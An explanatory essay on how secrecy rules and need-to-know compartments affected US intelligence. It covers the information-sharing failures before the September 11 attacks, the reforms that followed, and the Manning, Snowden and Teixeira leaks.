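Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked in counterintelligence, and the FBI once had him help study whether Moscow had a spy inside the bureau. In later years he searched the FBI's computerized case files for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that the bureau had done far too little to restrict and monitor such searches. Hanssen did not need these files for his work, so a computer system that enforced the formal access rule with narrow enough compartments could have blocked his searches, and a reviewer who checked the search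 records might have caught him.

Stricter rules at one agency would not have saved every agent. Aldrich Ames of the CIA gave Moscow the names of Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, two KGB officers secretly working for the FBI, in June 1985, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI named them again in October. If the CIA had kept their names from Ames, Moscow would still have learned them from Hanssen four months later. To protect them, both agencies would have had to let fewer people know their names, and the people running the case at each agency would still have had to know them.

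### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994 Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission argued in its 1997 report that secrecy is a form of government regulation that controls what people may know rather than what they may do. People outside the government usually cannot find out that a particular secrecy rule exists, so they cannot challenge it.

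The comparison between classification and regulation was mainly about incentives. When an agency regulates factories, the owners complain about the expense and economists can estimate it. An official who classifies a document loses nothing, and the harm falls on people who never see it. Officials therefore have little reason to hold back, even when secrecy brings little benefit.

The government and its contractors were spending more than $5 billion a year on guards, safes, background checks and other protection. That figure didn't include the harm from bad decisions, such as planning a landing without independent analysts, or from delays in sharing useful knowledge. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, kept Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor from publication for five years, although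 she had based it entirely on public documents.

Moynihan's favorite example was the decoding of Soviet messages that had exposed Fuchs and Hall. In his book *Secrecy* (1998), he argued that the Army never told President Truman about it, and that Truman therefore did not know how strong the evidence of Soviet spying was. Other historians doubt that Truman knew so little.

The regulation argument is better at explaining why officials classify too much than at showing how much they should classify. The benefits of secrecy are also hard to measure. Holloway's group tried to weigh them against the drawbacks for a single mission, with access to every document and witness, and could not say how much risk any of its proposals would have added.

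The commission accepted compartments but thought that officials would protect important secrets better if they had fewer unimportant ones to guard. It proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of releasing information against the need for secrecy, and making most secrets expire after ten years unless an official renewed them. Moynihan introduced a bill based on these ideas, but Congress did not pass it. In 2000 Congress created a board to advise the president on releasing old secrets, but did not change who decided whether to classify new ones.

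## Dispersed warnings before September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. The CIA had learned in January 2000 that one of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa, and in March 2000 that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which was responsible for finding terrorists inside the country, did not start looking for either man until late August 2001.

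Investigators reconstructed most of this story. The fullest accounts are the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004). Both use false names, such as John and Mary, for many of the officials involved.

### From Malaysia to Los Angeles

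In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA) analyzed communications connected with a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. It learned that several members of an "operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The NSA had three first names, Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, which it passed to the CIA and the FBI.

The NSA could also have supplied Nawaf's surname, because earlier intercepts in its database identified him as Nawaf al-Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid's. According to the chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* in the 9/11 Commission's report, the NSA tried to answer every request from other agencies but "waited to be asked", and nobody asked. With the full name, the State Department would quickly have found that it had given Hazmi and Mihdhar US visas at almost the same time and place.

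The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. Within hours, on the morning of January 5, 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a report to FBI headquarters and the New York office that included the visa and Mihdhar's stated destination, New York. At about four that afternoon, a CIA desk officer added a note telling him to hold off for now. She attributed the instruction to the unit's deputy chief, whom investigators called John.

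The agent could not send the report, or even mention its contents over the telephone, without the CIA's permission. About a week later he e-mailed John to ask whether it was a "no go" or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply. The draft was still in the computer in mid-February, and the CIA never sent it.

Nobody investigators interviewed remembered the report, and the Justice Department's inspector general could not determine why the CIA had held it back. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), the unsent report was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. If so, nobody decided to hide the visa from the FBI, but the information did not get there because the agent needed permission and the paperwork was unfinished.

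About three hours after writing her note, the same desk officer told several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI, so anyone who read her message had reason to think the FBI already knew about them. She could not say later who had told her the documents had been sent, and neither inspector general could confirm that they had.

The FBI did learn about Mihdhar's trip from a CIA officer working at FBI headquarters, who told two supervisors there. He then e-mailed his CIA colleagues a record of exactly what he had said, in case the FBI complained later. The record does not mention a visa. The FBI kept the information only in briefing papers and an e-mail, so an agent who searched its case files for Mihdhar's name would not have found it.

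On January 8, Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them because its warning arrived too late. A week later Mihdhar and Hazmi flew on to Los Angeles. In early March, officials in Bangkok reported Hazmi's full name and his flight to Los Angeles, and another CIA office replied that it had read this "with interest". The CIA did not tell the FBI or ask the State Department to put either man on its watchlist, which embassies and border officials used to spot suspected terrorists.

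The two men did little to hide. In San Diego they used their own names to rent an apartment, open bank accounts and get driver's licenses, and the telephone directory listed Hazmi. At the end of May they moved into the home of an FBI informant. Mihdhar went back to Yemen in June.

### The wall

When Mihdhar's name came up again in 2001, the FBI had its own internal division, which officials called the wall. It consisted of the rules, and beliefs about those rules, that separated intelligence investigations from criminal ones.

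The wall was meant mainly to protect the rights of people under investigation and the government's chances of convicting them, whereas most compartments exist to keep secrets from spies. American investigators normally need evidence of a crime to get a search warrant. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a special court can also approve wiretaps and searches if the target is probably an agent of a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group. Prosecutors might have used these warrants to get around the ordinary rules, so courts asked whether the "primary purpose" of the surveillance was to gather intelligence. If prosecutors had been running the investigation, a judge might exclude the evidence from a trial, or the special court might refuse the warrant.

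The written rules grew out of the case of Aldrich Ames, the Soviet spy in the CIA. In 1994 Richard Scruggs, the new head of the Justice Department office that dealt with the special court, worried that agents and prosecutors had worked together too closely on it. He proposed a "Chinese Wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations and wanted his office to decide when agents could consult prosecutors. The FBI and the department's Criminal Division objected, and in July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno signed a compromise.

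The 1995 procedures required the FBI to notify the Criminal Division when facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise the FBI on how to keep a prosecution possible, as long as they did not direct or control the intelligence investigation. The procedures covered contacts between the FBI and prosecutors and did not regulate what one FBI agent could tell another.

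Officials soon acted as if the rules were much stricter than they were. Scruggs's office discouraged contact with prosecutors, and agents came to believe that a single conversation could lose them a warrant. A senior FBI official told them that unauthorized contact was a "career stopper". Sometime between 1995 and 1997, the FBI also began to separate its intelligence agents from those working criminal cases. When the Justice Department's inspector general later interviewed staff at FBI headquarters, most were not familiar with the 1995 procedures and had apparently learned the rules from each other.

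Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, had warned in December 1995 that this way of working was "inherently and in actuality very dangerous". It became more restrictive in 2000, when officials discovered errors in about 100 applications to the special court. Many of the errors concerned the wall. The FBI had told the court, for example, that separate teams in New York were handling criminal and intelligence cases, but the agents had been working on each other's cases.

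The court responded by requiring FBI staff who read intelligence from its warrants to sign a certificate acknowledging that they needed the court's approval to pass the material to criminal investigators. One former supervisor said that people called the certificate "a contempt letter" and feared losing their jobs if they shared anything. The NSA could not quickly tell which of its own reports drew on these warrants. To avoid delaying them, it marked all its counterterrorism reports to the FBI as requiring NSA approval before they could be shared with criminal investigators, except for information about a direct threat to life.

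In 2002, after Congress had loosened the 1978 act, an appeals court ruled that neither the act nor the Constitution had ever required the wall. The judges said they understood why the Justice Department had tried to avoid trouble with the courts in 1995. The original caution was reasonable because courts had been applying the primary-purpose test, but officials had much less reason to keep FBI agents from giving each other leads.

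### The investigation of the *Cole* bombing

In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. FBI agents from New York led the investigation and soon learned that a man known as Khallad had helped direct the attack.

In January 2001 a CIA officer showed two photographs from the Malaysia meeting to an informant the CIA shared with the FBI. The informant did not recognize Mihdhar in one, but he was 90 percent certain that the man in the other was Khallad. This linked Mihdhar to a man the FBI badly wanted to find. An FBI agent was present for most of the interview but did not speak the informant's language, and his friend the CIA officer usually did not translate for him. The CIA recorded the identification only in internal cables that the agent had no access to. He thought the reports he did receive contained everything the informant had told the CIA.

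Even the most important clue that the CIA failed to pass on was partly mistaken. The informant had mistaken Hazmi for Khallad in a photograph. Khallad had been in Malaysia too, but he was in a picture that nobody had shown the informant.

By May 2001, John had moved to FBI headquarters as the CIA's representative. Reports of coming attacks were increasing, and on May 15 he reread the old cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up". Although he worked among FBI officials, he did not suggest to them that either man might be in the United States, because he was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia.

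John gave three of the photographs to Jane, an FBI headquarters analyst who was working on the *Cole* case. He told her Mihdhar's name but not that anyone had identified Khallad. On June 11 she took the photographs to a meeting with the investigators in New York and asked whether they recognized another suspect. The agents wanted to know why the people in the pictures were being followed and photographed.

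Jane had found the NSA's reports about Mihdhar, but their markings barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. The reports linked Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East, which the New York agents already knew from investigating al-Qaeda's 1998 attacks on two American embassies in Africa. The Commission thought this link would have made the agents very interested in Mihdhar. Jane might have had time to ask for permission, since she had begun planning the meeting by May 24 and the NSA usually answered such requests within one to five business days.

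Dave, a CIA analyst at the same meeting, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad. He did not volunteer any of it, and nobody asked him directly. He later explained that he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar got a new US visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

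### The search in August

John also asked Mary, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Malaysia material again in her free time. She found the cable about Mihdhar's visa on July 24, her first day on the task. On August 21, she found the one about Hazmi's flight and immediately understood its significance. The next day, immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on July 4, and they could find no record that Hazmi had left. The State Department put both men on its watchlist on August 24.

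On August 28, Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She labeled the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. When one of the *Cole* investigators read it and wanted to help, she told him that the wall kept criminal agents out of the search. She also thought he had to destroy his copy, because it contained NSA information. After consulting FBI lawyers, she told him that only intelligence agents could be present if the FBI interviewed Mihdhar. He wrote back that "someday someone will die", and she replied that she was not making up the rules.

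The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* bombing, so the criminal agents could have looked for him under their existing case. The NSA had approved giving them its information. Instead, the New York office gave the search to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and a hotel, and wrote to the Los Angeles office on September 11.

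| Date | Who knew what | Who needed it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2000 | The NSA had Hazmi's full name in its database | CIA officers tracking the men | Nobody asked |
| January 5, 2000 | The CIA knew Mihdhar had a US visa | The FBI and the State Department | The CIA never released the draft report, and nobody requested watchlisting |
| March 2000 | The CIA knew Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | The FBI and the State Department | CIA officers read the news and did nothing |
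| January 2001 | The CIA had a source who placed Khallad with Mihdhar | The *Cole* investigators | The CIA recorded it only in internal cables |
| May 2001 | John knew about the visa and the flight | His FBI colleagues | He was concentrating on Southeast Asia |
| June 11, 2001 | Jane had the NSA reports, and Dave knew about the visa, the flight and Khallad | The *Cole* investigators | Limits on sharing NSA and CIA information |
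| August 28, 2001 | Jane and the intelligence agents knew Mihdhar had entered the country | The *Cole* investigators, to join the search | A mistaken reading of the wall |

### The Phoenix memo and Zacarias Moussaoui

Two other warnings reached FBI headquarters that summer. On July 10, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He had noticed an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators at such schools in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies and get visa information on the students.

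No manager at headquarters saw the memo before September 11. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed a computer system that did not notify people when a document had their name on it and was so awkward to search that they rarely looked. Secrecy rules had little to do with the failure, since Williams had addressed the memo to the right units. The Commission doubted that a quick response would have uncovered the plot, partly because Williams was more worried about bombs on planes. But the memo might have made headquarters take the next warning it received more seriously.

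FBI agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui on August 15, 2001. Moussaoui, a French citizen, was paying to practice on a Boeing 747 simulator, although he knew little about flying and did not intend to become a commercial pilot. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. A Minneapolis supervisor told an agent at headquarters that he wanted to prevent a plane attack on the World Trade Center, but the agent dismissed the idea.

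The wall made it harder for the agents to get a warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop. Because they had opened an intelligence case, they needed the Criminal Division's permission, through headquarters, before they could ask a local prosecutor for an ordinary warrant. They tried instead for an intelligence warrant, which required connecting Moussaoui with a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but headquarters did not think that was enough.

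Ahmed Ressam, whom a customs officer had caught bringing explosives into the country in December 1999, could have supplied the missing evidence. He was already cooperating with investigators, and after the attacks he recognized Moussaoui from the training camps in Afghanistan. On September 13, British intelligence also learned that Moussaoui had trained at an al-Qaeda camp. The Commission thought either piece of information would have settled the argument over the warrant.

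On August 23, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, received a briefing about Moussaoui's arrest, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's case and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's own acting director did not hear of the arrest until September 11.

### Why the information did not reach the right people

In its recommendations, the Commission described three ways information had failed to reach the people who could use it: nobody asked for it, it went only into a compartmented channel, or officials refused requests for it.

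Hazmi's surname, which was in the NSA database, is the clearest case of information that nobody asked for. Nobody asked Ressam about Moussaoui either, although the government already had Ressam as a witness. Secrecy contributes to this kind of failure because people rarely ask for information they do not know exists. But the FBI could have shown Ressam a photograph of Moussaoui without knowing that the two had met.

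The identification of Khallad stayed in the CIA's internal cables, a compartmented channel. A senior officer on the Joint Staff told the Commission that plans and intelligence about al-Qaeda arrived in a red package that many generals and admirals lacked the clearances to open. Officials also removed details as they passed warnings to more people. President Bush's August 6 briefing on bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States mentioned possible preparations for hijackings and about 70 related FBI investigations. The version that a wider group of officials received the next day left out both.

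The New York agents' requests were refused in June and again in August. On July 5, an immigration official at a White House briefing on the threat asked for a summary to share with field offices but never received one. FBI headquarters also told the Minneapolis agents not to give the aviation authorities their full report on Moussaoui, so a supervisor sent an agent to the authorities' local office to provide the missing details in person.

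These categories leave out information that people received, read and did not act on. The CIA Office of Inspector General counted 50 to 60 people who read at least one of six cables about Mihdhar's and Hazmi's travel between January and March 2000. They included managers and junior staff at headquarters and overseas, some of them on loan from the FBI and the NSA. A month earlier, the CIA had reminded all its field offices to put suspected terrorists on the watchlist. The inspector general blamed excessive workloads, bad management and confusion about who was responsible, and concluded that the CIA had no working watchlist program.

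Compartmentalization is a poor excuse for this failure, because the CIA could have put the names on the watchlist without opening its internal files to anyone. But the count may overstate how many people failed to see why the information mattered. FBI staff on loan to the CIA said they often skimmed cables to see whether they had to do anything. Some readers may also have relied on the claim that the FBI already had the documents.

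In the *Joint Response to OIG Report*, CIA officials complained that the inspector general had used cables and e-mails selectively, and that nearly every charge they had managed to check had serious problems. The inspector general wanted an outside board to judge the responsibility of individual officers, but according to The Washington Times (2007), two successive CIA directors refused to set one up.

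### Predicting who will need a fact

The most famous failure before the attacks does not fit very well with the Commission's main argument against need-to-know, which is that the rule depends on predicting who will use a piece of information. In January 2000 it was easy to predict that the FBI would want to know about a suspected terrorist with a US visa, and the agent who drafted the report saw this the same day. Properly applied, need-to-know would have required the CIA to send the report, just as it would have required Groves to give the bomb designers the delivery dates he kept from them.

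The argument fits the events of 2001 much better. The CIA officer who heard the informant identify Khallad may not have realized what it meant. The reports Jane had about a facility meant little to her but a great deal to the agents she was meeting. To judge how much they needed the reports, she would have had to know their earlier case as well as they did. The agents could not argue well for seeing reports that nobody had described to them.

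Giving more people access would not have been enough, however. Four FBI employees on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit in January 2000 could read its internal cables. Each opened at least one document that mentioned Mihdhar's visa, but the FBI still did not find out about it. One had tried to read every incoming cable but found that there were too many. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the CIA thought at least one of the four was responsible for making sure the FBI got what it needed, but they did not think this was their job. Nobody had clearly told them to coordinate between the agencies, and they still needed the CIA's permission to pass anything on.

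### How much compartments explain

The Commission quoted Wohlstetter on how much easier it is to recognize the important signals after an attack. The Bin Laden unit sent out more than 1,000 reports between July 1999 and September 10, 2001, most of them to the FBI. The report on Mihdhar's visa was therefore an exception, and it is famous only because of what Mihdhar did later. But hindsight does not explain the whole failure, because several people saw the danger at the time, including the agent who drafted the report and Mary, when she found the cable about Hazmi.

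The number of warnings is a stronger objection. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, thought the government had received tens or hundreds of thousands of them. On May 24, 2001 alone, officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible terrorist cell in Canada. If every agency had shared every report with all the others, the important ones might have been even harder to find.

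The agencies also had too few people to read the warnings. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he had had 500 analysts working on threats from bin Laden instead of two. The CIA created a new branch for long-range analysis of terrorism in July 2001, and its chief started work on September 10. Secrecy rules made the shortage worse. The FBI had to use several of its analysts on the *Cole* case just to keep track of the certificates that the special court required. In New York, a squad of as many as 25 people shared one secure telephone.

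Al-Qaeda was also a fairly low priority for most of the government. It had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11. The head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center recalled that in January 2000 his staff thought the Malaysia case was interesting but not yet serious. Even after Jane learned that Mihdhar was in the country, she gave the New York office 30 days to respond. Better sharing of information would not have helped much if its recipients had given it the same low priority.

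The Commission pointed to one period when the government shared information much better. In the last weeks of 1999, after the arrests of Ressam and of a group in Jordan, warnings about terrorism reached local police and airport managers who normally did not see them. The Commission thought this openness was an important reason for the alertness that followed. But the report on Mihdhar's visa was held up in the first week of January 2000, even though agencies were still sharing unusually freely.

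It is also uncertain whether better sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought watchlisting alone was unlikely to have done so, since neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda found replacements when some of its members could not enter the country. Finding the two men in August would have taken luck as well as skill. Still, the FBI could have held both for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and the Commission thought detaining them might have derailed the plot. Following them earlier could have revealed more, because Hazmi had been living with Hani Hanjour, the pilot in their group, since about the end of 2000.

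The Commission listed ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001. Compartments seem to have been the main cause of two: the CIA's silence about Khallad in January 2001 and the failed meeting in June. They contributed to three others: the unsent report on the visa, the weak search for Mihdhar, and the handling of Moussaoui. The remaining five had more to do with inattention, poor coordination or unclear responsibility. For example, officials lost track of the men in Bangkok and did not act on the news of Hazmi's flight.

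This rough count probably understates the harm compartments did. They did not cause most of the original mistakes, but they kept the information from the people most likely to correct them. The 50 to 60 people who read the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi did not include the *Cole* investigators, who had the best reason to care. When one of those investigators finally read about Mihdhar in August, he immediately wanted to join the search.

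## Wider sharing, large leaks and new restrictions in government, 2001 to 2026

The 9/11 Commission wanted people to be able to search for information themselves, so that a warning could reach those who needed it even if its owner didn't realize who they were. American agencies had adopted much of this idea by 2009. Over the next few years several insiders copied large numbers of secrets, and the government began restricting access again.

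### How the Commission wanted sharing to work

The 9/11 Commission proposed that report writers separate the facts from the sources and methods at the start, so that as many people as possible could safely read the first version. Each agency would keep its own database, but staff at other agencies could search it. Anyone who needed more detail could ask for it, and the network's rules would determine whether they got it. Every query would leave a record of who had looked at what.

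In January 2000, for example, the CIA could have written that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, without saying how it had obtained a copy of his passport. An FBI agent in New York who searched for the name would have found that information without anyone at the CIA having to release a report. The agent could then have asked for more.

This design deals with the difficulty of predicting who will need a fact by letting the person working on a problem search for it. It works less well when the fact itself reveals its source, as with a remark that only three people heard. An audit trail cannot stop anyone from reading a document. It can deter people who fear being caught, and it can help investigators, but only if someone looks at it.

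The Commission wanted agencies to control access to each piece of data instead of access to the whole network, so that a clearance alone would not let someone read everything. Agencies would have had to decide which data each user could open, and several of the later leakers worked on systems where nobody had done this properly.

The Commission also thought that failures of "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" were symptoms of a deeper problem, which was that nobody had been in charge of a case across all the agencies. It therefore proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) that would combine intelligence on terrorism, plan what to do about each case, assign tasks to the agencies and check that they carried them out. As an example of such a case, the Commission described a suspected terrorist traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur, much as Mihdhar had.

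### What the government adopted

Congress had already weakened the wall before the Commission existed. The Patriot Act of October 2001 let the government use intelligence warrants when foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, even if it was not the primary one. It also let intelligence agents consult criminal investigators, and let investigators pass on foreign intelligence from grand juries and criminal wiretaps.

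The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies and gave the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) a basis in law. It also required the president to build a system for sharing information about terrorism among federal, state and local governments.

The agencies' general rule on sharing came more than seven years after the September 11 attacks. Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) describes Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the outgoing director of national intelligence signed that January. It made agencies "stewards" of their information instead of owners. Staff had a duty to find out whether other agencies held relevant information and to request it. Senior officials could still exempt information if sharing it might endanger sources, methods or activities.

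The directive separated discovery, or learning that a report exists, from reading it. Under *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a person who asked to read a report explained their job and why they needed the report. The steward had to accept this explanation as proof of need-to-know unless there was specific information to the contrary. To refuse, the steward generally had to show in writing, with specific facts, that the risk significantly outweighed the need.

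The new rules moved much of the burden of proof from the person asking for information to the person refusing it. In June 2001, the FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing could only argue with an analyst about photographs she would not explain. Under the new rules, they could have appealed to a review board at their own agency, then to the director.

The appeal was slow, however. The steward had ten working days to answer, and the requester's board had five more to decide whether to object. The two agencies' boards then had seven days to settle the dispute and three to send it on, and the director's staff had fifteen to prepare the file. If everyone used all the time allowed, a dispute would take 40 working days, or eight weeks, to reach the director. A dispute over a request made on June 11, 2001, would have reached the director in early August. Emergencies had a faster procedure, but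 the agents could not have known in June that their request was an emergency.

People cannot ask for a report that does not appear in their searches, so the rules gave the review boards access to exempt information and required them to look for things their colleagues needed. Board members could see everything unless the director restricted their access. This made them full coordinators, with the usual risk that one of them might be disloyal.

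### The Christmas Day bomb

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His device caught fire but did not explode. An al-Qaeda group in Yemen had sent him.

The government already had several clues. On November 18 his father had told American embassy officials in Nigeria that he feared his son was under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Other agencies had fragments of intelligence about the group's plans and about a man who was probably Abdulmutallab. The embassy recommended putting him on the No Fly list, but officials at the CIA and NCTC thought the evidence met only the lower standard for a general database. The State Department at first missed his US visa because someone had misspelled his name.

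In its summary of a review of the case, the White House (2010) concluded that this failure differed from the one in 2001 because analysts at the CIA and NCTC could see all the relevant information but did not combine it. The government had deliberately given both organizations that job as a safeguard, yet no part of the government took responsibility for following the threat through to the end. Analysts were concentrating on possible attacks inside Yemen, and their computers did little to help them link a name in one report with a fragment in another.

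The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) found more problems with information sharing. At least three of the 14 failures it listed involved access. The CIA did not send reports to all of its own offices that needed them, and it did not distribute one key report outside the agency until after the attack. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because her computer profile was misconfigured.

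The two findings are mostly compatible. The White House wrote about analysts at the CIA and NCTC, while the committee also considered people elsewhere who followed Yemen and might have recognized the danger in the unsent report. But most of the committee's list concerns poor searches, overly strict standards and analysts who were busy with something else. Officials told the committee that the clues were scattered among thousands of other reports.

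So the Commission's remedy for sharing had largely worked, but it was not enough to prevent the 2009 failure. That failure better fits the other half of the Commission's diagnosis, because there was still nobody clearly in charge of the case. One failure cannot show how often the new system succeeded, though. The White House said analysts had stopped many attacks since 2001, but outsiders cannot check this because most of those cases are secret.

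The committee wanted the CIA to give more analysts access to its operational cables. An outside panel disagreed with one of the committee's proposals to widen access to counterterrorism information. The committee published its report on May 24, 2010, the same week the Army arrested an intelligence analyst in Iraq for leaking hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

| Leaker | Job | Amount taken | How need-to-know failed | Official response |
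|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst near Baghdad | More than 700,000 documents | Users of the military's Secret network could open files unrelated to their work | A presidential order required agencies to watch for insider threats; the Pentagon blocked copying to disks on most of the network's computers |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor and system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii | About 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's estimate, which Snowden disputes | Administrators could get around limits that applied to ordinary users | The NSA required two people for some administrators' tasks and began cutting the number with special access |
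| Jack Teixeira, 2023 | Computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard | Hundreds of documents | He could read intelligence reports on a Top Secret network he helped to maintain | The Air Force disciplined 15 people; the Pentagon tightened its tracking of secure rooms and Top Secret papers |

Manning's job was to study militias around Baghdad. The material she gave to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, included about 480,000 military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan and about 250,000 State Department cables from embassies worldwide. The first cable WikiLeaks published was about Iceland. Nobody noticed when Manning copied files onto a rewritable CD disguised as a music CD.

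After September 11, the State Department made its cables available on the military's Secret network so that soldiers and diplomats would share more. It cut that connection in November 2010. In October 2011, President Obama tried to avoid a general retreat from sharing by ordering the creation of a committee responsible for both sharing and protection. ODNI's 2011 plan, *Strategic Intent for Information Sharing*, also called for agencies to improve sharing and protection together.

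Snowden began copying files in 2012. The NSA restricted what ordinary employees could read, but administrators needed broad access to move files and repair systems. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), Snowden wrote that he was the only employee of the Hawaii site's Office of Information Sharing. He built a program there that automatically collected documents from several agencies' networks, and many of the files he later passed to journalists came from it.

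The NSA was slow to fix the weakness. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special access or fully installed the technology to monitor them. Two years later, the NSA's inspector general found that some data centers were not properly following the two-person rule.

Teixeira shared secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. At first he typed out passages, and later he posted photographs of printed documents. His superiors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, and in October they ordered him to stop digging into it. A colleague saw him reading it again the following January, but he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023.

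The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that if any of three people who knew most about this behavior had reported it properly, the unit could have cut off his access months sooner. They held back partly because they feared security officials would overreact.

The inspector general also criticized a practice called "know your why". Teixeira's unit had invited its technicians to regular intelligence briefings so they would understand why their network mattered. The briefings contained more secret detail than this required, and they made colleagues less sure when to question a technician's need-to-know. Feynman's lecture to the punched-card operators had a similar purpose. But Teixeira's unit didn't need to show technicians the analysts' reports to explain that analysts used the network to follow the war in Ukraine.

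### Did wider sharing cause the leaks?

Manning's case is the best evidence that it did. If the State Department had kept its cables off the military network, she could not have taken them. But the cables made up only about a third of what she took. Most of the rest were the military's own reports from two wars, which an Army analyst might well have been able to read before 2001.

For the others, it matters more that organizations give technical staff wide access to keep computers running. Koval's job as a radiation-safety officer in the Manhattan Project gave him similarly wide access. Agencies can reduce this risk by encrypting files so that an administrator can move them without reading them, or by requiring a second person for sensitive tasks. With either measure, an analyst in one agency could still find a report in another.

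Large leaks can also happen without any sharing between agencies. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish the next year. A CIA task force concluded in 2017 that his unit had not compartmented its most sensitive tools, that staff shared administrators' passwords, and that the computer system had no effective controls on removable disks. The system also did not monitor its users, so the task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It admitted that the CIA might never have discovered the theft if a foreign government had received the data and not published it.

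Agencies can let analysts search widely without letting them copy without limit. An analyst might have a good reason to open any one of 250,000 cables, but hardly anyone needs to download all of them. An automatic limit on downloads could have stopped Manning early without hiding any individual cable from her. It would have done less against Teixeira, who took much smaller amounts over a longer period, and stopping him depended more on supervisors acting on what they saw.

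In December 2013, a panel that President Obama had appointed after Snowden's leaks proposed replacing both "need to know" and "need to share" with "work-related access". Everyone whose role required certain information would get it, but people with clearances who were merely interested would not. This is close to what need-to-know was always supposed to mean. It would have kept Manning away from cables about Iceland, but it would not have solved the problem the Commission raised, because someone would still have to decide in advance what each role requires.

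### The public-interest defense

Defenders of Snowden argue that secrecy had blocked the normal ways of correcting a mistake. His first major disclosure was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give its customers' call records to the NSA every day. Some members of Congress knew about the program and objected, but could not tell the public why. In March 2013, a senator asked the Director of National Intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director answered that it did not do so "wittingly".

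After the disclosure, an independent government privacy board reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress ended it in its existing form a few weeks later. All of this would probably have taken longer without a leak, because people cannot challenge a program in court if they do not know that it affects them.

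The House Intelligence Committee replied in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, and that many described military and intelligence programs of great interest to foreign enemies. Critics also object to one person deciding for the country which secrets to reveal, and point out that Snowden never took his concerns to the congressional committees or an inspector general. His defenders answer that contractors had little legal protection if they complained, and that the committees already knew about the phone records program and had let it continue.

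These arguments are largely about different documents. The court order alone would have been enough to start the debate about phone records, so the defense of publishing it does not cover everything else he copied.

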